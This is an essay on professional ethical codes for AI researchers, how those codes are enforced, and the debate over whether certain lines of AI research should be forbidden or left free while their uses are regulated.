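# Ethical Codes for AI Researchers and the Question of Forbidding Lines of Inquiry

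## Codes, research limits and the terms of the debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the design and study of computer systems that do things people otherwise do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Professional societies, and later conferences and companies, have written ethical codes for AI researchers. These mostly concern honest conduct and safe products. A separate debate is about whether researchers should avoid studying certain questions at all. Physicists had this debate over nuclear weapons, and biologists over engineered microbes, before it reached AI.

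A researcher might think of a method that would train a general AI model with a tenth of the computation. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model performs well on a large body of data. Engineers measure that work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ with her method, and if cost falls in step, a training run of 100 million dollars would cost 10 million. A hospital or a gang of fraudsters could then afford a model that had been out of reach, and a large company could spend the same 100 million on a model that would have cost a billion the old way. Her research does no harm in itself, so most existing rules are hard to apply to it.

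### Principles, codes and licences

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published statements of principles for AI, according to Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). An expert group that advised the European Commission proposed four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out why a system decided as it did. Mittelstadt objects that reasonable people sincerely hold different meanings of a word like "fairness", and that these meanings lead to different designs, so agreeing on the word settles little. The researcher with the cheaper training method could accept all four principles and still not know what to do, because the method would let more people afford a model, which seems fair, but would also let more people do harm with one.

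A code of ethics is a profession's written statement of the duties its members owe to the public, clients and colleagues, so it applies to an identifiable group of people. In 1989 Frankel, then head of the Office of Scientific Freedom and Responsibility at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, divided such codes into three types. Aspirational codes declare ideals, educational codes help members interpret their situation, and regulatory codes supply rules for monitoring and discipline. According to *Examining the professional codes of design organisations*, he saw these types as parts of a continuum and expected a single code to contain elements of all three.

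Rappert (2004), in *Towards a Life Sciences Code*, named the three types of code: a "code of ethics" sets out ideals, a "code of conduct" gives advice, and a "code of practice" is backed by penalties. Usage elsewhere is looser, and a "code of conduct" may well carry sanctions. A code's title is therefore a poor guide to what matters, which is whether the code is enforceable. A code is enforceable if some body can investigate a breach and impose a penalty that the offender cannot easily escape.

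Rappert's examples, which concern biologists whose work others might turn into weapons, show how much the wording of a code matters. The American Society for Microbiology published a code in 1985 that obliged its members to discourage any use of microbiology "contrary to the welfare of humankind", but left the phrase undefined. The Australian Society for Microbiology more specifically forbade its members to engage knowingly in research for the production or promotion of biological warfare agents. But its code also makes members responsible for protecting the community from microbiological hazards, and Rappert points out that both supporters and opponents of a disputed germ-warfare defence project could have quoted it. A clause in an AI code against "research that endangers the public" would be open to much the same dispute, since a researcher could argue that wider access to AI protects people.

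Penalties for breaking a code vary as much as the codes' wording. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, two of the largest societies in computing and engineering, have codes of ethics and can expel a member. Mittelstadt notes that they have no formal sanction beyond that. Software work rarely requires a licence, so an expelled member can usually keep working, which makes the codes barely enforceable.

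A doctor who loses her licence can no longer lawfully treat patients. Social work shows how an ordinary code of ethics can acquire this kind of force. ASWB's *Professional regulation* describes a 2025 meeting of the Association of Social Work Boards, whose members regulate social workers in North America. The president of the Canadian Association of Social Workers told the meeting that her association's new code was aspirational. A participant from Oregon said her state had written the code of ethics into its regulations and used it to sanction people who broke it. The association's lawyer attributed the difference to legislation, because only a government can compel compliance.

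Few places have done anything comparable for software. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes software professions as legally unregulated in several countries and lacking a general licensing standard, and asks how lawmakers can impose duties on AI developers when those developers are not a defined group. The United States tried licensing software engineers through an exam introduced in 2013 by NCEES, the council that sets the country's engineering licensing exams. Five sittings drew 81 candidates in total, and the council decided to drop the exam after April 2019. The low turnout is not very surprising, since engineers can write software without the licence.

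### Where research can be restrained

People worried about the cheaper training method could intervene at four points. They could restrict the choice of question, by discouraging or forbidding the search for such savings. They could restrict the method of research, meaning how the researcher tests her idea. They could restrict publication. Or they could restrict only application, meaning how people use the result.

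Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga (2021), in *Research in AI has Implications for Society*, describe how the Coalition for Critical Technology wrote to Springer Nature in 2020 about a forthcoming paper on using facial recognition to predict criminality. The coalition argued that the science was unsound and that such technology reproduces injustice. It asked the publisher to withdraw its offer to print the paper and to refuse similar studies, and Springer Nature announced that it would not publish the paper. Rejecting one paper restrains publication, but a standing refusal to print a whole kind of study comes close to restraining the question itself, because few academics will spend years on work that no journal will take. IBM and Amazon restrained application by halting the development of facial recognition software for police use. Clearview, by contrast, cancelled its contracts with everyone except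 law enforcement.

Most existing regulation of research governs its methods. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that approves research on human beings before it starts, must confirm that a study meets a list of criteria. The first criterion in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, the government's online text of the rule, is that risks to the subjects are minimized. Laboratory safety rules similarly govern how people handle pathogens or radiation. Both kinds of rule let scientists study any question they like, as long as their methods are acceptable.

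American review boards must count the importance of the expected knowledge as a benefit of a study, but they are instructed not to count the harm that applying it might do later. In the wording reproduced by The Chicago School, an American university, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when it assesses the risks.

Some reviewers find this too narrow. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on human research, recommended that boards consider people who are not subjects, such as the sexual partner of someone in a trial or a community that a finding might stigmatise. The committee wanted this duty to be limited. It also acknowledged that the rules do not cover studies of data that identify nobody, even where their conclusions could harm a group.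 Work on a training method involves no human subjects, so the researcher would normally have no reason to approach a board.

The codes concentrate on method partly because of their history. Mittelstadt traces the Nuremberg Code of 1947 to Nazi experiments on human beings, and the American reforms of the 1970s to the Tuskegee study, in which public health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. The victims were identifiable people under the researchers' control, and a rule about consent would have protected them if anyone had applied it. The focus on method is also practical, because a committee can spot a dangerous procedure in a written plan and have the scientist change it without changing her question. Harm from a finding, however, depends on what strangers do with it, perhaps years later. American free speech law makes a similar distinction, since officials can limit when and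 where people march far more easily than what the marchers say.

Restricting the question limits the ends of research rather than the means. The objection is to the knowledge, or to the search for it, so changing the methods may not make the project acceptable. Silk (2019), in *Forbidden Knowledge in Scientific Research*, cites the philosopher Janet Kourany, who argues that scientists studying differences between racial groups or between the sexes should look for social explanations first and turn to biological ones only if those fail. Better consent forms would not meet her concern, which is that stereotypes stay respectable as scientific possibilities during the years researchers take to refute them.

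The line between means and ends is not clean, because a limit on means can also close off a question. Some facts about the human body can be learned only through experiments that consent rules forbid. The same can happen in AI. Suppose a rule allowed the researcher to try her method only on small models. The rule is written as a limit on means, but it would also prevent her from learning whether the saving holds up in a large model, which may be what she wants to find out.

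### Dual-use research

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Shang (2021), writing about the life sciences, defines it partly by intention, as research with a benign purpose that someone else could misuse for hostile purposes. Research done for military purposes can also have beneficial uses. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga mention leg exoskeletons, which engineers first developed for warfare and which proved useful in rehabilitation.

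Nearly all knowledge is dual-use in this weak sense. The chemistry used to make fertiliser can also be used to make explosives, and a manual on locks can help a burglar as well as a locksmith. Because the term is too broad to identify which research to restrict, policymakers in the life sciences use a narrower one, dual-use research of concern, for work that someone could misuse directly and with grave effect. Some governments impose duties on research with misuse potential. Denmark, for example, requires a licence, and violations can lead to fines or imprisonment, according to the National Academies' *Appendix E*.

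The cheaper training method is hard to place on this scale. It is far from direct misuse, because anyone who wanted to do harm with it would still have to gather data, pay for 10²⁴ FLOP of computing, train the model and find a harmful use for it. How grave the effect could be depends on what a model of that size can do, and people who expect dangerous models soon will judge that very differently from people who do not. The method also has a wider effect than a single dangerous recipe, because it might lower the cost of many later models as well as the one she had in mind. If a law covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could use her method to build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold.

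### What each kind of rule would require of the researcher

A code would leave the decision with her. Mittelstadt describes the ACM and IEEE codes as comparatively short and theoretical, with few specific norms. Such a code would require her to consider the public good and then decide for herself. A more detailed code might have her consult colleagues who work on security, or write down who stands to gain from a tenfold saving, but she could do all of this conscientiously and still go ahead.

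If a review committee had authority over work without human subjects, it would require a plan before she started. It could approve the project, refuse it, or attach conditions, such as keeping the experiments small, restricting access to the code, or returning to the committee before any large training run. The committee would have to rely on a forecast, since neither she nor its members would know yet whether the method worked.

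Under a publication rule, she could do the research but would have to submit the finished paper for review before release. The reviewers might let her announce the saving but not the method, delay the paper, or send it only to people they had vetted. The rule would not stop her employer from using the method in-house. It would also be hard to decide what to withhold, because rivals who learned only that a tenfold saving exists would know that the search is worth the money.

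A ban on the line of inquiry, meaning the question or family of questions she is pursuing, would require her not to look for such savings at all, or to stop once she saw where the work was heading. A draft treaty against artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability across most domains) contains a research ban. Because she has already had the idea, the ban could restrict only what she does next, which means running experiments, using computing time and discussing the idea with a colleague. The drafters would also have to decide whether the ban covers someone who found the saving while fixing a fault in her software.

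Writers on these questions fall roughly into four groups. Supporters of professional codes think researchers can largely govern themselves if they accept clear duties to the public and hold one another to them. Defenders of free inquiry, such as Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga, would let scientists pursue any question by ethical methods and have governments regulate what people do with the answers. Advocates of project review want a committee to examine risky work case by case, before it begins or before publication, with the power to change or stop it. Those who would forbid certain lines of inquiry believe that some answers are too dangerous to look for, however careful the method.

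## What the existing codes ask of AI researchers

Four codes bear most directly on AI research. The ACM and the IEEE wrote theirs for computing and engineering in general. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for the field, adapted its code from the ACM's. The fourth is from NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. None of these codes lists questions that nobody may study, but two clauses in the NeurIPS code come fairly close.

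### The ACM code and AAAI's version of it

The ACM (2018) addresses its current code to all computing professionals, including students, teachers and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", but only ACM members must commit to it. The preamble describes the code as a basis for decisions and "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", so members must weigh conflicting principles against each other.

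Principle 1.2 of the ACM code is "avoid harm". Harm means negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones, such as unjustified injury, unjustified disclosure of information and unjustified damage to the environment. Members who cause harm by accident must undo or limit it as far as possible. If they build harm into a system deliberately, as weapons designers do, they must make sure it is ethically justified, so the principle does not rule out weapons research. Members should also think beforehand about everyone their decisions affect, and report any sign that a system could cause harm. If their managers do nothing, they may need to "blow the whistle", though the ACM warns that careless reports can also do harm.

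Principle 2.5, on evaluating computer systems, calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them often as the system changes in use, or not deploy it. For example, a hospital whose diagnostic program kept learning from new patients would have to keep checking that it still worked. This duty concerns deployment, so a researcher could study an unpredictable system in the laboratory without breaching it.

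AAAI adopted its code in January 2019. It changed "computing professional" to "AI professional" and kept most of the ACM's wording, including both of these principles, but it altered the rule on personal information. The ACM tells members to use such information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, whereas AAAI tells them to use it only in line with applicable laws and regulations. A researcher who collected millions of faces from public websites in a country with weak privacy law would find the ACM's version harder to satisfy.

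Neither society gives much guidance on what to study. Principle 3.1 lists research, alongside design, testing and maintenance, among the activities in which the public good should always be an explicit consideration. Principle 2.6 is more relevant to choosing a topic. Before accepting an assignment, a professional should judge whether the work is feasible and advisable, and her own ethical judgment "should be the final guide" in deciding whether to do it. Under principle 2.9, on security, the best option may be not to implement a system whose misuse is predictable, but this is only advice, and it applies to systems rather than research questions.

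The researcher with the cheaper training method would find arguments on both sides. She should take into account that some misuse of cheaper models is predictable, at least in general terms. But she should also consider whether the results of her work will be broadly accessible (principle 1.1) and share technical knowledge with the public (principle 2.7), and openly publishing a method that cuts training costs tenfold would serve both aims.

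### The IEEE and NeurIPS codes

The first clause of the IEEE's code commits members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, to try to follow ethical design and sustainable development practices, and to protect other people's privacy. The code binds members, and IEEE SA's *Participant Behavior Individual Method*, a guide from the IEEE's standards arm, extends the core principles to everyone who helps write the organisation's technical standards, which can include non-members.

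One core principle of the IEEE code is to avoid injuring others "by false or malicious action". Honest work on cheaper training is neither false nor malicious, so a critic would have to rely on the broad duty to public welfare. No clause of the code covers the choice of research topic.

NeurIPS adopted its code in April 2023. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji called it an initial version that would change as machine learning did. NeurIPS can apply the code without a membership list because it covers anyone who submits a paper, reviews papers or organises the conference.

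Much of the NeurIPS code concerns research methods. Authors who hire people online to label data must pay at least the minimum hourly rate where the work takes place. They must go through their institution's ethics board for research on human participants, if it has one. If it doesn't, they can arrange an informal equivalent, such as review by colleagues. They should not use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them.

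A second part concerns consequences, which NeurIPS mostly asks authors to consider or disclose. They should consider whether someone could foreseeably use their technology to injure people, and whether it could help with fraud, harassment or discrimination. But NeurIPS does not accept "research whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", and it prohibits the circulation of work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". It only strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people rights such as privacy, free speech or liberty.

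The sentence about weapons is the nearest thing in the four codes to a forbidden line of inquiry, but it is narrow because it depends on the primary goal of the work. A paper on how a drone can follow a moving person might give mountain rescue as its purpose, but an army could use the same method. The sentence about illegal activity has a different problem, because what is illegal varies by country and some laws are unjust. The code partly addresses this by letting authors explain that they could not comply with a law because of human rights violations.

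The NeurIPS code mostly favours openness in publication. Every submission should include enough information for others to reproduce the results, so NeurIPS would be a poor venue for the researcher to announce her saving while withholding the method. The code makes a partial exception for models with a high risk of misuse, which researchers should release with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. Her paper would contain a method and no model, so the exception might not help her.

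### How the organisations enforce their codes

| | Who may complain | Who investigates and decides | Heaviest penalty | Someone who is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | "Individuals", about members of the ACM or its special interest groups | Chair of the ethics committee and the chief executive; then the governing council or a panel of three | Expulsion | Outside the ethics code, but subject to separate policies on harassment and publication |
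| AAAI | Members; the code does not mention complaints from outsiders | Executive Council, or a committee it appoints | Expulsion | No penalty under the ethics code; removal from events under the events code |
| IEEE | Anyone with personal knowledge of the facts | Conduct committees, a hearing board and the Board of Directors | Expulsion | Subject to review only for conduct in IEEE activities |
| NeurIPS | Anyone, by writing to a hotline | The code names no body | Refusal to let the work be presented | The code applies to everyone who submits |

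The ACM has published the most detailed complaints procedure. A complaint should identify the clause at issue and normally has to arrive within 180 days of the alleged breach. It goes to the chair of the Committee on Professional Ethics, who can dismiss it or offer the accused member a remedy that settles the matter. Otherwise, the chief executive or their appointees interview those involved and examine documents. The ACM tries to finish this stage within six months. The chair then decides, in consultation with the chief executive, whether the member broke the code, and recommends a remedy.

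A member who disputes the result can have a hearing before the ACM Council, the society's governing body, or in some cases before three council members picked at random. The council must decide whether the breach more likely than not occurred, and whether it shows a lack of integrity or gives some other reasonable cause for action. Any decision needs the votes of three-quarters of all council members. Under the 2022 procedure, appeals went to the ACM's president, but a separate ACM Appeals Committee now decides them. An appeal must contain new material or other substantive information that might change the outcome.

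The ACM's sanctions include a letter of admonishment, counselling, community service, a ban from conferences and a ban on publishing in some or all ACM publications. Mittelstadt's 2019 remark that the ACM has no formal sanction beyond expulsion therefore needs some qualification. An academic can do without ACM membership, but a ban from publishing in ACM journals and conference proceedings could damage her career. SIGCHI, the ACM's group for research on how people use computers, has described a central database of people under sanction, which conference chairs must consult before they appoint volunteers. Some bans last for life. However, a person banned from attending a conference can still write a paper for it if a co-author presents it, and SIGCHI points out that the database is only useful if people complain.

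The ACM keeps these proceedings confidential. It may tell its members that the council has acted against someone, but it doesn't have to, and it expects participants to destroy their copies of the documents once a case is over. An article in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, reports that some people want it to disclose more. Because of the secrecy, no public body of past decisions builds up. A researcher who wonders what "avoid harm" requires can't look up earlier rulings, as a lawyer can for "negligence", and has to rely on the invented case studies that the ACM publishes.

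AAAI can discipline members, up to suspension or expulsion, for violating either its ethics code or its *Code of Conduct for Conferences and Events* (2019), which deals with harassment, intimidation and disruption. Both codes refer to the same rule in the AAAI bylaws, which requires the Executive Council to give the member written notice with reasons, hold a hearing, and then win the votes of two-thirds of all Council members. Only the events code applies to non-members, since it covers everyone who attends, including sponsors. AAAI can therefore remove a non-member who repeatedly disrupts a talk, but it cannot use its ethics code to discipline a non-member for publishing dangerous research.

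At the IEEE, a Conduct Review Committee gathers information and prepares findings. According to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*, outcomes range from an educational measure to the loss of membership. Under the IEEE bylaws (2022), a member can be expelled only after a hearing board recommends a sanction and two-thirds of the members of the Board of Directors who are present vote for it. The directors can reduce the recommended sanction but not increase it. An expelled member can return only if two-thirds of the directors present agree.

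A recent lawsuit, *Min Wu v. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, Inc* (available on FindLaw), challenged the IEEE's use of some of these powers. In 2024 the IEEE concluded that Wu, then president of its Signal Processing Society, had violated its code of ethics by making statements that harmed another member's reputation. It removed her as president and barred her from leadership positions through December 2027. She argued that the IEEE had used the wrong procedure and owed her a hearing. A New York appeals court ruled against her on 30 December 2025. It treated the bylaws as a contract between the organisation and its members, and held that the IEEE had followed its own rules and that its conclusion was not irrational.

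The ruling suggests that American courts will let a society discipline its members under a broadly worded code, provided it follows its own procedure. By the same reasoning, a code doesn't bind someone who never joined, because that person has made no contract with the society. A member can also leave, which at AAAI takes only a written resignation. The codes are therefore enforceable mainly against people who value their membership, their office or their access to a society's journals.

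The IEEE dispute was about what one member said of another, not about a choice of research topic. A complaint about a topic would be much harder to prove. If a colleague reported the researcher to the ACM for working on cheaper training, the council would have to find that she had probably broken a particular clause. The relevant clauses mostly require her to consider harm and take care, so notes of a meeting at which she and her colleagues discussed misuse would be a good defence. The NeurIPS organisers could refuse her paper, but she could submit it to another conference or put it on her own website.

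### Signed commitments and the European Parliament's code

Researchers have also made promises outside their societies. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI, which thousands of people later signed. Under the first principle, the goal of AI research should be beneficial intelligence, not "undirected" intelligence. Another calls for strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Unlike the societies' codes, that principle singles out a specific kind of research, but it permits the research under precautions. The Asilomar principles have no complaints procedure and no penalty.

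In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of commitments. The same software that helps to design a vaccine might help someone to design a toxin. The signatories agreed to avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Each signatory has to judge what is likely to cause harm, but the commitment on DNA is easier to check because a laboratory's invoices show where it bought its DNA. Screening at this stage is also useful because a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it.

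AI in general has few such points. The researcher with the cheaper method might rent computing power from a company that vets its customers, but others could later run the method on any suitable machines.

In February 2017, the European Parliament proposed a code for robotics engineers in an annex to a resolution that asked the European Commission for new civil law on robotics. The code took its main principles from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. It also called on researchers to follow the precautionary principle by anticipating how their work might affect safety and taking proportionate precautions. The same annex contained a code for research ethics committees and model licences for designers and users. Compliance was to be voluntary, and the resolution was not a law, so the code for engineers imposed no legal duties. It also did not list any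 forbidden subjects.

### The case for professional self-government

Defenders of professional codes can concede most of this and still think codes valuable. Their first argument is that codes set shared standards. Cherri Pancake, the ACM's president in 2018, called its code "a contract among ourselves as professionals" and described computing professionals as the first line of defence against misuse. Don Gotterbarn and Marty Wolf, who chaired the ACM's ethics committee, wrote that a main function of the code is to help people notice whom their work affects. Their example is a reading app that meets its technical requirement by letting people with poor sight enlarge the text, but explains how to do so in type too small for them to read.

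Nobody in that example meant any harm, and a ban on dangerous topics would not have prevented the harm. Defenders of the codes can argue that many failures in computing are like this, and that researchers who routinely ask who might suffer will catch more of them than a prohibition would. Common standards also help when laboratories compete. A laboratory that spends three months testing a model may lose customers to one that spends a week, so it has more reason to test if it expects its rivals to do the same. This only works if the rivals do test, and experiments are needed to find out whether codes change behaviour at all.

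A code may also help an employee who refuses an instruction. For example, a manager might tell an engineer to release a system although nobody on the team can predict its risks and nobody plans to monitor it afterwards. The manager could dismiss a personal objection as nerves, but if the engineer is an ACM member, she can point to principle 2.5 and say that her profession regards such a release as wrong. The code also allows her to disclose confidential evidence of a breach to the appropriate authorities.

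The IEEE can give more practical help, as its bylaws allow it to support engineers and scientists who put their livelihood at risk by following its code. Its ethics committee first investigates the request and reports to the Board of Directors, which may then publish findings in the person's favour. The IEEE can also take part in a court case as an outside adviser, though only on the ethical principle involved. The board decides whether to do any of this. The IEEE cannot order a company, which has no contract with it, to take an engineer back.

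The last part of the defence is that professions can act sooner than legislatures. In Stanford HAI's interview *Rob Reich* (2022), the Stanford political philosopher argues that AI is advancing far ahead of public policy, which makes professional norms more important. He compares AI with gene editing, where researchers agreed to a moratorium on altering human eggs, sperm and embryos. When one scientist broke it, his colleagues shunned him, conferences withdrew their invitations, and no journal would publish his work. The Chinese government later imprisoned him. Reich doubts that most people could name any AI scientist who has been shunned over a model, and thinks someone who built a program to predict criminality from faces would probably lose no professional opportunities.

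Reich's example is better support for professional norms than for written codes. On his account, the gene-editing scientist was hurt because other scientists would not deal with him, and they could have refused without a written code. Reich does not think norms are enough, however. He also wants outside auditors and something like the review boards that oversee medical research. He has little faith in individual companies' codes because bad practice can continue elsewhere.

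A profession also has the advantage of wider geographical reach than a national government. The ACM had nearly 100,000 members in 190 countries in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*, and the same code applied to all of them.

Professional societies can revise their codes without waiting for a parliament, but they don't always do so quickly. The ACM took 26 years to replace its 1992 code, a period in which the internet came into public use. Neither the ACM nor AAAI appears to have revised its code since the ACM's 2018 update, although AI systems have changed enormously. Some neighbouring professions have acted more recently. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code of professional conduct in April 2026 and gave the rise of AI as one of the reasons (ICE, 2026). The Australian Computer Society's *Professional Ethics,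 Conduct and Complaints* lists the society's code as under review.

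## The case for leaving inquiry free and regulating its uses

Defenders of free inquiry would let the researcher look for her cheaper training method, test it and publish it, and would have governments act against anyone who used it to do harm. Few of them claim an unlimited right to inquire. But in the 1970s, during the dispute over recombinant DNA research, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another, petitioners at the University of Michigan demanded that scientists be free to pursue whatever inquiries they chose. Taken literally, that would allow a doctor to infect unwilling patients for research. More careful defenders accept rules on method and object only to rules about which questions scientists may study. The philosopher Philip Kitcher replies that studying some questions hurts disadvantaged people, however carefully scientists do it.

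Part of the argument is about who decides. According to *Who Decides Who Decides?*, an essay from the recombinant DNA dispute, most university teachers hold a basic belief that nobody should constrain inquiry arbitrarily, least of all people outside the community of peers. Handler, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, suspected that some supporters of regulation wanted to use government power to suppress the ideas the research might produce. He also regarded experiments as inseparable from free inquiry. If he is right, letting biologists think about a question but forbidding them to test their answers would leave them very little freedom.

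### Polanyi on who can choose the problems

The best-known theoretical defence of the position is *The Republic of Science* (1962), in which Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued against central planning. *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (Hartl, 2012) reports that the Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin told Polanyi in 1935 that science existed to serve economic needs and that pure research was a futile idea. On this view the state should direct research centrally, as it directed the production of goods.

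Polanyi compares scientists to a group of helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, few of the pieces will fit together. If they work in sight of one another, each can respond as soon as someone else places a piece. A supervisor who told everybody what to do would slow them down, because the group could then achieve only what the supervisor could see. Scientists cooperate in the same way, by responding to each other's published results.

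He argues that no scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of science, so the knowledge needed to pick promising problems is scattered among thousands of specialists. Each can see the next step in her own area better than a central authority can. And no one can foresee the practical uses of a discovery. An authority that chose problems for their usefulness would therefore choose badly and keep scientists away from the work they were best placed to do.

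Polanyi's main example is relativity. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC panel and could not think of any technical use for Einstein's theory, which was then forty years old. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Neither Einstein nor anyone else could have foreseen the bomb in 1905, since a dozen or more major discoveries still had to come first. But the example is weaker than it looks, because physicists were already building the bomb during the broadcast. Those closest to the work knew what they were making, which suggests that foresight improves as research approaches an application.

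Polanyi also describes an attempt at coordination that he took part in. In 1945 the committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society, the country's academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects. He helped compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. One recommendation, for a strong school of analytical chemistry, never reached him in Manchester, even though he was a professor of chemistry there. This is modest evidence, since the Royal Society had no power over the universities.

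Polanyi thought scientists' freedom should be limited by other scientists. They control one another through appointments, grants and journals, and they judge work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. None of these criteria concerns danger, so a brilliant but dangerous result would pass all three.

His argument is also a weaker case against a ban than its admirers sometimes suppose. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it", he writes, citing the Soviet Union's suppression of genetics for twenty-five years. He accepts that a government can stop a whole branch of research, but argues that it can't know what it will lose. He also sets aside industrial and government laboratories, which matters for AI because companies do much of the work on large models. A company already picks problems for their usefulness and may hide its results from rivals,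 so its researchers don't work in open view of other scientists, as his argument assumes.

### Cohen's demand for a general rule

Carl Cohen, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, published "When May Research Be Stopped?" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1977, while his university was arguing over recombinant DNA research. He asked opponents of the research to state the principle on which they would stop it, since a prohibition without one would be arbitrary. The principle had to cover recombinant DNA research, and its supporters had to be willing to apply it to other research too. Cohen thought that none of the proposed principles could meet both conditions.

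A rule against seeking any knowledge that someone might misuse would cover recombinant DNA research, but also most of chemistry. A rule against research that will probably cause a disaster is much more acceptable, but its supporters would have to show that a disaster was probable.

Someone who wants to forbid certain AI research could propose a rule between these two, such as a ban on research with even a small chance of killing a large part of humanity. That rule would still allow most chemistry research. The dispute would then be about evidence and who has to supply it. Cohen's test is useful because it makes this question explicit, but it doesn't prove that no acceptable rule exists.

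Cohen (1979) was also concerned about the harm restraint can do, pointing out in *Moral Issues in Medical Experimentation on Humans* that moral limits on experiments affect the future well-being of very many people. The outcome is the same for a patient who dies because nobody found a treatment as for one who dies in a trial, though the first patient is harder to identify.

### Marchant and Pope on what goes wrong with bans

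In *The Problems with Forbidding Science*, Marchant and Pope (2009) base their case more on how laws work than on principle. They argue that people who want to prohibit research usually want legislation, and they give five reasons why legislation is poorly suited to the purpose.

- **Bans are hard to enforce.** Scientists can move to a country that permits their work, and an international ban requires countries with different values to agree. Every country on record at the United Nations favoured a ban on cloning to produce a child, but the attempt failed because they disagreed about also banning cloning for medical research.
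- **Legislators write imprecise rules.** After the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, American states considered bills with at least 14 definitions of human cloning. Some were so badly drafted that they appeared to make identical twins a crime.
- **Research is unpredictable.** Insulin came out of an investigation of digestion in 1889. Work on bacterial enzymes in the 1960s led to the tools that biologists now use to cut and splice DNA. A ban might also prevent scientists from finding a defence against the danger that prompted it.
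- **Laws outlast the knowledge behind them.** In 1958 the United States banned food additives that caused cancer in animals, when legislators thought such substances were rare. Scientists later found that about half of all chemicals could do so at very high doses. Congress did not change the rule until 1996.
- **Politicians have their own motives.** Some members of Congress refused to pass a widely supported ban on cloning children unless it came with a more controversial ban on medical cloning.

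Enforcement can be a problem even within one country. Embryonic stem cell research was a felony in South Dakota while a state agency in California was giving out hundreds of millions of dollars for it. The law professor Hank Greely, quoted in the British magazine New Humanist, advised stem cell researchers to work in California.

Several of these reasons also count against regulating uses. The rule on food additives regulated a use, since it restricted what companies could put in food but left scientists free to study whatever they liked. Legislators can define a forbidden product as badly as a forbidden experiment, and a business can move abroad as easily as a laboratory. Only the argument from unpredictability is stronger against banning research than against banning a use, because a ban on a use leaves the knowledge available for other purposes.

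Even that argument has limits. Doctors developed one of the first chemotherapy drugs from nitrogen mustards, chemicals related to the mustard gas of the First World War. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, told New Humanist that she doubts this justifies weapons research, since nobody would claim that we needed chemical weapons to get chemotherapy. Scientists may be able to make the same discovery through other research.

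Marchant and Pope would reserve legal bans for the most severe and unavoidable risks, and keep those bans as narrow as possible. For other risks they prefer codes, peer pressure, voluntary standards and occasional limits on publication. They also concede that some technologies might be so dangerous that a government could not responsibly let them be developed and then try to control misuse.

### Legal rights to scientific freedom

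Several legal systems give researchers some protection. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, commits states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". It also gives everyone the right to benefit from scientific progress. The treaty permits legal limits that promote the general welfare in a democratic society, so a government could defend a ban on dangerous research on those grounds. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

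Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be "free of constraint", but Article 52 allows limits if they are proportionate, are set by law, and leave the essence of the right intact. The Charter binds EU institutions, and it binds member states only when they implement EU law.

Germany's protection is stronger. Article 5(3) of its constitution, the Basic Law, makes research free and gives parliament no general power to restrict it by ordinary legislation. A restriction has to rest on something else the constitution protects, such as human life. Yet Germany also banned genetic research on human embryos in 1990, and was among the first countries to ban research that could lead to cloned children. A government bound by a constitutional right to research needs a weighty reason to restrict it, but can still ban some research.

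The EU AI Act, the main European law on AI, comes close to the policy that defenders of free inquiry want. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A researcher could therefore study a training method without meeting the Act's requirements. If her employer then used the method to build a model and sold that model in the EU, the Act would apply to the model.

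This division works well if the danger begins when a company sells or uses a model. It offers less protection against an accident in a laboratory, or against a published method that someone outside Europe uses.

### The First Amendment and AI research

In the United States, the government's power to restrict AI research depends largely on whether that research counts as speech protected by the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025) analyse this question in *Governing AI R&D*, written for legislators who want to restrict dangerous AI. They favour such restrictions, which lends weight to their warnings about the legal obstacles.

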